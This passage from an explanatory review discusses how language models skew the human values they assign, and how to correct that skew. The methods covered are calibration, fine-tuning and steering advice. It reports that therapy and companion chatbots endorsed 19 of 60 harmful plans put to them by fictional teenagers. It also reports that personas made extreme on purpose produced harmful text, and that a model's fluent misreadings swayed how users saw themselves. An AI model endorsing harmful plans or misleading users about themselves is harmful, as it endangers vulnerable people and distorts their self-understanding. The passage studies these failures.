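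Very small probabilities also distort the correction. If three answers have probabilities of 0.01, 0.29 and 0.70 with the profile, and 0.001, 0.199 and 0.80 without it, dividing at α = 1 gives 10 for the first answer. Its corrected probability is then 81%, even though the model almost never gave that answer. At α = 0.5, its corrected probability is a more reasonable 18%.

Researchers therefore have to choose α by comparing the model's answers with real people's. An α of 0.5 worked for two models on this set of questions, but a researcher with no human data can't tell whether it will work on another survey. The method also requires the probability of every answer, which some commercial models don't provide. The paper tested it only on multiple-choice questions with ordered answers and measured success by the average, so a corrected model could match the public's average benevolence and still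 give the wrong answer for most individuals.

### Trying it on value labels

The same method could be adapted to labelling, although nobody appears to have tested it there. Researchers would run the labelling prompt once with the text and once with a blank in its place, then divide each label's probability in the first run by the α-th power of its probability in the second. The blank run would show which labels the model favours without any text.

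Here are invented probabilities for the applicant who wants to be head of department, with only three labels for simplicity:

| Label | With her text | Blank text | Corrected, α = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.46 |
| Achievement | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.35 |
| Benevolence | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.19 |

The model's first choice changes from achievement to power, without any instruction to look for power.

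The adaptation would probably correct less than this example suggests. Most of the wrong benevolence labels in the Russian test were on universalism texts, and running the model on a blank text can't detect a confusion that arises only when the text is about equal rights or strangers in need. Dividing out the default would also remove the benevolence label from some texts that do express benevolence.

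A model's skew toward a common value might also be justified. The VKontakte experts found benevolence three times as often as power, so a skew toward benevolence is partly accurate for such posts. A blank text is an odd thing to label, so several neutral texts, such as a bus timetable or a list of ingredients, might give a better estimate of the model's default than a single blank one.

### Training on labelled texts

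Fine-tuning, or training a model further on examples of the task, can teach distinctions that are hard to put into a prompt. Zhu and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 13B, a small and now very old model, to label arguments with 20 value categories and explain each label. The original dataset had about 5,400 training examples, with few for the rarer values. The researchers had GPT-4o-mini write roughly 8,000 more, many of them about those values.

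The trained model labels each text five times. The system accepts any value that appears in more than 80% of the runs and drops any that appears in fewer than 20%. It sends only the values in between, about three per text, to GPT-4o with their definitions. The table shows F1 scores on the test set.

| System | F1 |
|---|---|
| Llama 2 13B, prompt only | 0.27 |
| BERT, fine-tuned | 0.41 |
| Llama 2 13B, fine-tuned on the original data | 0.45 |
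| GPT-4o, prompt only, all values at once | 0.52 |
| Llama 2 13B, fine-tuned with explanations and extra data | 0.57 |
| GPT-4o, prompt only, one value at a time with reasoning | 0.58 |
| Fine-tuned Llama 2 13B with GPT-4o | 0.69 |

The combined system was also noticeably better than the ordinary fine-tuned models on rare values. That should reduce the under-assignment of values such as hedonism, though a higher F1 score doesn't prove that it does. The extra data could introduce its own skew, because a model trained on GPT-4o-mini's examples of hedonism learns to identify hedonism as GPT-4o-mini depicts it.

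A fine-tuned model is often less reliable on new kinds of text. Chen and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini on up to 30,000 tweets, news excerpts and Reddit comments labelled with moral foundations, then tested it on four other types of text. Prompting the model without fine-tuning gave the best result in 12 of 20 comparisons. Fine-tuning on only 50 or 300 examples often made the model worse than no fine-tuning. On a dataset labelled with Schwartz's values, fine-tuned models likewise did better than prompted models on texts similar to their training data but worse on unfamiliar ones.

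Fine-tuning can introduce its own skew because the model also learns how common each value was in its training texts. A classifier trained on news, where hedonism is rare, may identify it too rarely in holiday posts. But unlike suppressing a model's representation of morality, fine-tuning doesn't require access to the model's internal activity.

### Correcting what a model writes

When a model writes advice or stories, researchers can tell it which values to express. *Personalized Alignment* tested this with Llama 3.1 8B, using value profiles from real people. For each advice request, the system picked the two relevant values that mattered most to the user and told the model to prioritise them over relevant values that mattered less. The paper then measured how closely the reply's ranking of values matched the user's.

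| Method | Rank correlation with the user's values |
|---|---|
| No information about the user | 0.13 |
| Age, gender, politics and ethnicity | 0.13 |
| Full value profile | 0.29 |
| Selected values | 0.37 |
| Selected values, plus fine-tuning for each value | 0.52 |

In a separate comparison, removing the lower-priority values from the prompt cut the correlation from 0.36 to 0.30. Telling the model which values to play down evidently helps, whereas a neutrality instruction treats every value alike. But human readers rated the selected values only 0.19 points higher on a six-point scale than in ordinary replies. Power and achievement were among the hardest values to steer towards, even with fine-tuning. The strongest method also lowered human ratings of the model's logic from 4.10 to 3.88 out of 5.

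Asking about neglected values individually can help too. *Pseudo-Deliberation* used GPT-4o to rewrite people's dilemmas so that each version centred on a different value. When GPT-4o could choose the values, it strongly favoured benevolence and security. The researchers then asked it to rewrite each dilemma around one neglected value at a time, or answer "no" if the value didn't fit. The final collection still had 950 dilemmas about benevolence and 902 about security, compared with 309 about power and 222 about tradition. Some of that gap may be legitimate, since not every dilemma can centre on tradition.

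Another option is to correct the finished text. In the same paper, GPT-4o often raised power, achievement and stimulation in its reasoning and then left them out of its advice. The paper's system labels the values in a reply, compares them with a target and rewrites the reply to fit. This improved results more reliably than correcting the reasoning beforehand. However, the same labelling system guided the rewriting and measured the result, so some of the improvement may come from fitting replies to the labeller. If the labeller applies the label "power" too rarely, the rewritten advice could overemphasize power.

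### Choosing a correction

For simulated surveys, contrastive calibration is the best-supported choice if some real answers are available to set α. For labelling, it makes sense to start with clear definitions and a few hundred human labels, which show whether the model's labels are skewed and in which direction. Fine-tuning is worth the expense mainly when the texts to be labelled closely resemble the training texts.

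| Correction | What it needs | Measured effect | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Definitions with exclusions | A prompt, and human labels to refine it | Kappa of 0.62 with people for the whole system | Missing values that a text only implies |
| Rule against counting value names | A prompt | Not measured separately | Ignoring people who name a value sincerely |
| All values in one prompt | A prompt | F1 for authority up from 0.21 to 0.43 | Favouring values at the ends of the list |
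| Revising the prompt against expert labels | Expert labels | Fewer wrongly assigned values | Copying the experts' own skew |
| Stricter voting | Several runs | Total labels down from 2.1 to 1.1 times the experts' | Leaving the skew between values in place |
| Contrastive calibration | Answer probabilities, and human answers to set α | All six categories near the human level for Qwen3-32B | Overshooting, or removing a correct default |
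| Fine-tuning combined with prompting | Thousands of labelled texts and a trainable model | F1 of 0.69, against 0.58 for the best prompt | Poor results on new kinds of text |
| Naming values to prioritise in written advice | A target profile | Correlation with the profile up from 0.13 to 0.37 | Little visible change, especially for power |

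## What harm can skewed assignments do, and should they always be corrected?

Correcting a skew takes work and can introduce new errors, so it matters how much harm the skew does. Researchers have shown that models make errors when inferring individuals' values and that simulated populations can differ greatly from real ones. Nobody appears to have shown that a skewed value label caused someone to lose a job, hurt a patient or led to a bad policy. Those harms are plausible, but the case for them still rests mostly on argument.

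### Misreading a person

In *AI and My Values*, Yun, Su and Wang (2026) had 20 people in their twenties chat for about a month with "Day", a chatbot built on Claude Sonnet 4 that posed as a friend. The participants sent about 160 messages each, on subjects such as work, hobbies and family. Gemini 2.5 Pro then read each person's chats and answered a 57-question values questionnaire as that person. The participants had filled in the same questionnaire themselves, and in a long interview they compared the two sets of answers.

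On a six-point scale, the model's answer was within one point of the person's own 64% of the time. The table shows some of the 19 values. Kappa measures agreement beyond chance.

| Value | Within one point | Weighted kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Achievement | 79.4% | 0.41 |
| Benevolence (care) | 76.2% | 0.33 |
| Hedonism | 65.1% | 0.33 |
| Power (dominance) | 55.6% | 0.23 |
| Tradition | 54.0% | 0.15 |
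| Security (societal) | 54.0% | 0.08 |
| Face | 50.8% | 0.07 |
| Power (resources) | 49.2% | 0.11 |

Yun and colleagues single out dominance and face, which means protecting one's public image, as the most misread values. Their figures support this for face but not for dominance, since four values had fewer answers within one point. The percentages correspond to 63 answers per value, so dominance is only one answer ahead of tradition. (Three questions for 20 people would give 60 answers, so the table seems to include a 21st person.)

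Yun and colleagues' results are weak support at best for the connotation theory, which predicts that Gemini would rate people too low on power because power is unflattering. They do report that their models tended to understate tradition and power and to overstate autonomy, but their examples include errors in both directions, and the agreement scores don't show the direction of the errors. Gemini gave one man 5 out of 6 for wanting the power to make people do what he wants, when he had given himself 2. It had taken his playful attempts to "psychoanalyse" the chatbot as an appetite for control. It gave another man 2 for wanting to be wealthy, when he had given himself 5, partly because he had mentioned eating a cheap kebab.

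Some of the ratings were low simply because the subject never came up. Gemini gave one participant a 2 for caring about his country's stability because he hadn't talked about it, but he rated himself 5. People chatting with a friend about their day probably don't often mention wanting authority or honouring customs either.

The same participant began to agree with the low rating after reading the model's explanation. Others changed their minds for better reasons, such as realising they had misunderstood a question. Either way, a model's interpretation of people's values can change how they see themselves, and a wrong interpretation can be as fluent as a correct one. Most participants (17 of 20) also worried about companies building value profiles, but no company used the profiles in this study, so it provides no evidence of that harm occurring.

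### Skewed advice

People have worried about the values behind chatbots' advice almost since chatbots appeared. *Assessing the Alignment of Large Language Models With Human Values* (Hadar-Shoval, Elyoseph and colleagues, 2024) tested Bard, Claude 2, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in August 2023. Each model completed a 57-item values questionnaire ten times, describing the personality its creators wanted it to have. Compared with the answers of 53,472 people from 49 cultural groups, all four models' answers put more weight on universalism and less on achievement and power.

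The researchers then gave the models two mental-health dilemmas. One set universalism against power, and the other set self-direction against tradition. In all 80 answers, the models chose universalism or self-direction, consistent with their profiles.

The dilemmas are a limited test of whether a model's value profile predicts its choices. Every model made the same choices, so the results can't show whether a model with a different profile would have chosen differently. GPT-3.5 also chose self-direction ten times out of ten, although it was the only one of the four models that didn't rate self-direction reliably higher than people do. No therapists answered the dilemmas, and they might have made the same choices.

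*Knowing But Not Doing* (2026) describes a much broader test of 15,000 multiple-choice questions based on 3,000 Reddit requests for advice. The values models reported corresponded only weakly to the values behind the actions they chose, and the same was true of people. A model's questionnaire answers are therefore an unreliable guide to the advice it will give.

The main fear is that people from conservative or collectivist cultures will receive advice that suits Western liberals. Hadar-Shoval and colleagues argue that the mismatch could distress patients, but they didn't measure distress. *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?* (2026) warns that advice could nudge users in collectivist societies away from their culture's values. *Growth First, Care Second?* (2026), which draws on 5,728 real dilemmas, raises the possibility that models will amplify some values and suppress others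 on a large scale.

*Deflecting the Value Compass*, a 2026 experiment, provides some evidence of an effect on users. People's value priorities moved towards a personal focus while they were using language models, and the advice they wrote themselves reused words and ideas from their conversations with the models. In Schwartz's theory, the values with a personal focus include self-direction but also power and hedonism, so people hadn't simply adopted the emphasis on kindness in a model's outputs. The shift had receded by the next task. Such a brief effect might still matter to someone who makes a decision during the conversation.

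### Simulating the wrong public

A skewed simulation could mislead a government about millions of people. *The Failure Happens Before the Drift* (Atif, Saha and Choudhury, 2026) simulated about 1,200 people based on respondents to the World Values Survey and had them discuss topics such as unemployment benefits. Each simulated person had a position on two scales, one from traditional to secular values and the other from survival to self-expression values. Survival values put economic and physical security first.

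Another model, Gemini 3 Flash, judged which values each simulated person expressed in the first two conversations and over the whole series.

| | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Gemma 4 E4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Showed their assigned values at the start | 44.2% | 44.6% | 32.1% |
| Changed noticeably later | 1.9% | 3.9% | 6.4% |
| Ended up traditional and survival-oriented (10.3% assigned) | 18.4% | 37.2% | 39.2% |
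| Ended up moderate on both scales (19.8% assigned) | 13.0% | 7.7% | 6.6% |

Suppose a government used such a simulation to predict how people would react to a higher retirement age, one of the topics. With Gemini or Gemma, nearly four in ten of the simulated people would put tradition and security first, compared with one in ten of the people they represent, and most of the moderates would be missing. The government would probably overestimate the opposition and might drop a compromise that many real people would accept. If the model also exaggerated differences between groups, as GPT-4o did when it played left-wing and right-wing people, the country would seem more divided than it is. The government might even take the low rate of later change as a sign that the simulation was reliable.

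Some of the shift may come from the judge rather than the simulated people. People discussing pensions, unemployment and fair prices for farmers tend to talk about economic security whatever their values, as in Kostina and colleagues' interviews. The judge also agreed only moderately with two human annotators on a sample of 40 conversations, scoring 0.41 on a scale like kappa's.

Removing the demographic details from the prompts seemed to help a lot. GPT-4o then showed the assigned values in 71% of cases. But Atif and colleagues ran this test on 82 simulated people chosen to cover every combination of values evenly. This left fewer moderates, who are harder for models to portray, so part of the improvement may come from the easier mix of people.

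Earlier research mostly found that models lean towards liberal, Western values. A researcher who corrected for that lean without checking would have pushed these simulated publics even further towards security and tradition.

### The case for neutral labels

A value label can be accurate whether or not the value is admirable. Skew makes labels wrong more often for some people than for others. A model that under-assigns power, pleasure or tradition repeatedly mislabels the people who care most about those things. It describes them as kinder or more adventurous than they are, so any advice or simulated opinion based on that description will not fit them.

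An accurate label isn't always in a person's interest, though. An employer who learns that an applicant wants power might reject her, while the wrong label, "achievement", might get her the job. The participants in *AI and My Values* often wanted an accurate profile for themselves but also wanted to choose what others could see. This is a good reason to restrict access to profiles, but not to leave the skew in place. The skew would also give the applicant a false picture of herself, and applicants with accurate labels would lose out to those with flattering ones.

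### Why advice can take sides

An adviser has to consider what would be good for someone as well as what that person wants. *Public Health Risk Management, Policy, and Ethical Imperatives* describes a test in which fictional teenagers proposed harmful plans, such as avoiding all human contact or dating an older teacher, to ten therapy and companion chatbots. The chatbots endorsed 19 of the 60 proposals. Telling them that no value is better than another could lead them to endorse more, because they would have one less reason to object.

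Human therapists don't aim for complete neutrality either. According to *Development and validation of the Chinese mental health value scale*, a large survey of psychologists, psychiatrists and other professionals found a consensus that values such as autonomy and good relationships should guide therapy. But 94% of respondents were white, so the consensus may partly reflect one culture's idea of a healthy life.

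As a labelling instruction, the statement that no value is good or bad can simply mean that approval of a value shouldn't affect the answer, which almost anyone can accept. Taken literally, it is a moral claim that many people reject. A Christian may believe that caring for others is better than seeking status, and a hedonist believes that pleasure is good in itself. Schwartz's theory doesn't support the literal claim, because it doesn't rank values morally, and the lack of a ranking doesn't show that no value is better than another.

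A model that took literally the claim that no value is good or bad still wouldn't be a neutral adviser. If it always deferred to the client's goals, it would prioritize freedom of choice and tolerance, which belong to the values of self-direction and universalism.

A labelling prompt can avoid the dispute by including a sentence such as "Choose the value that the text expresses, whether or not you approve of it." This requires the same fairness without making a moral claim, and it clearly applies to labelling rather than advice.

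### When a faithful portrayal does harm

Speaking in someone else's voice is a kind of description, but it can hurt people in ways a label can't. In *When Personas Become Harmful*, Shen, Logeswaran and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o-mini comment on controversial topics as characters who each represented one of Schwartz's values. Characters based on power produced harmful text in 72% of cases and those based on tradition in 60%, compared with 38% for universalism and 33% for stimulation.

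These rates don't reflect ordinary use, because the researchers deliberately made the characters more extreme to provoke harmful responses. The figure for power also rests on only 76 cases. Still, although models that played antisocial people in surveys remained fairly considerate, a sufficiently extreme character can evidently overcome that restraint.

The definition of harm probably accounts for part of the ranking. Shen and colleagues based it on UNESCO's principles of global citizenship, which include respect for diversity and care for the common good. These principles closely resemble universalism, so a speech promoting dominance is more likely to violate them than one promoting tolerance. The researchers acknowledge that people can disagree about what counts as harmful.

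Shen and colleagues also trained models on milder versions of the harmful responses. The table shows average scores from 0 to 1 for harm and for faithfulness to the character.

| Model | Harm before → after | Faithfulness before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.65 → 0.39 | 0.82 → 0.77 |
| Qwen3 14B | 0.62 → 0.25 | 0.84 → 0.64 |

Gemma became much less harmful and only slightly less faithful, so a model can often express an unpopular value without abusing anyone. Qwen's harmfulness fell more, but so did its faithfulness. How much faithfulness to give up depends on the purpose. A researcher who simulates a public debate needs some intolerant characters, because some real people are intolerant, but a companion app has less reason to include them.

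### A coaching tool that does both

One proposed compromise is to require a model to be neutral when it describes people but let it take sides when it advises them. A coaching tool is a hard case because it does both. Suppose the applicant who wants to be head of department describes her plans to such a tool, which infers her main value and then advises her. The table shows what the tool might do.

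| Inferred value | If it defers to her values | If it also favours benevolence |
|---|---|---|
| Power (correct) | Explains how to win the post | Explains how to win the post and suggests consulting colleagues before big decisions |
| Benevolence (wrong) | Suggests mentoring junior staff instead | Suggests mentoring junior staff instead and praises her concern for others |

When the tool infers benevolence, it steers her away from a job she wants without giving her any argument against wanting it. If it instead infers power and then suggests consulting her colleagues, she can recognise the suggestion as advice and ignore it. The compromise is right in this respect, because even a tool that favours some values needs to start from an accurate description.

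But description and advice don't stay separate once she sees her profile. Being told that she values power might embarrass or encourage her, even if it's true, and a softer word such as "leadership" would change the meaning. If talking to a model temporarily shifts people towards a personal focus, a tool that infers her values halfway through a session may also partly be measuring its own influence. It would be better to use something she wrote before the session, or a questionnaire she repeats a few days later.

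Some coaches could avoid ranking values almost entirely. *The effects of values-based digital microinterventions on mental health and valued living* describes acceptance and commitment therapy, which helps people clarify their values and act on them, whatever those values are. The paper cites research suggesting that whether people live by their values may predict their mental health better than which values they hold. This approach depends even more on an accurate description of the client's values, because they determine the goals. It would still need limits for a client whose goal was to control a partner.

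The applicant should therefore write down what she wants from the job before she sees the tool's reading, because a fluent explanation can be hard to resist. The tool should then present its reading as a guess, show her the passages that support it and any that don't, and let her correct it before giving advice. If the tool then recommends something for her colleagues' sake, it should tell her so.
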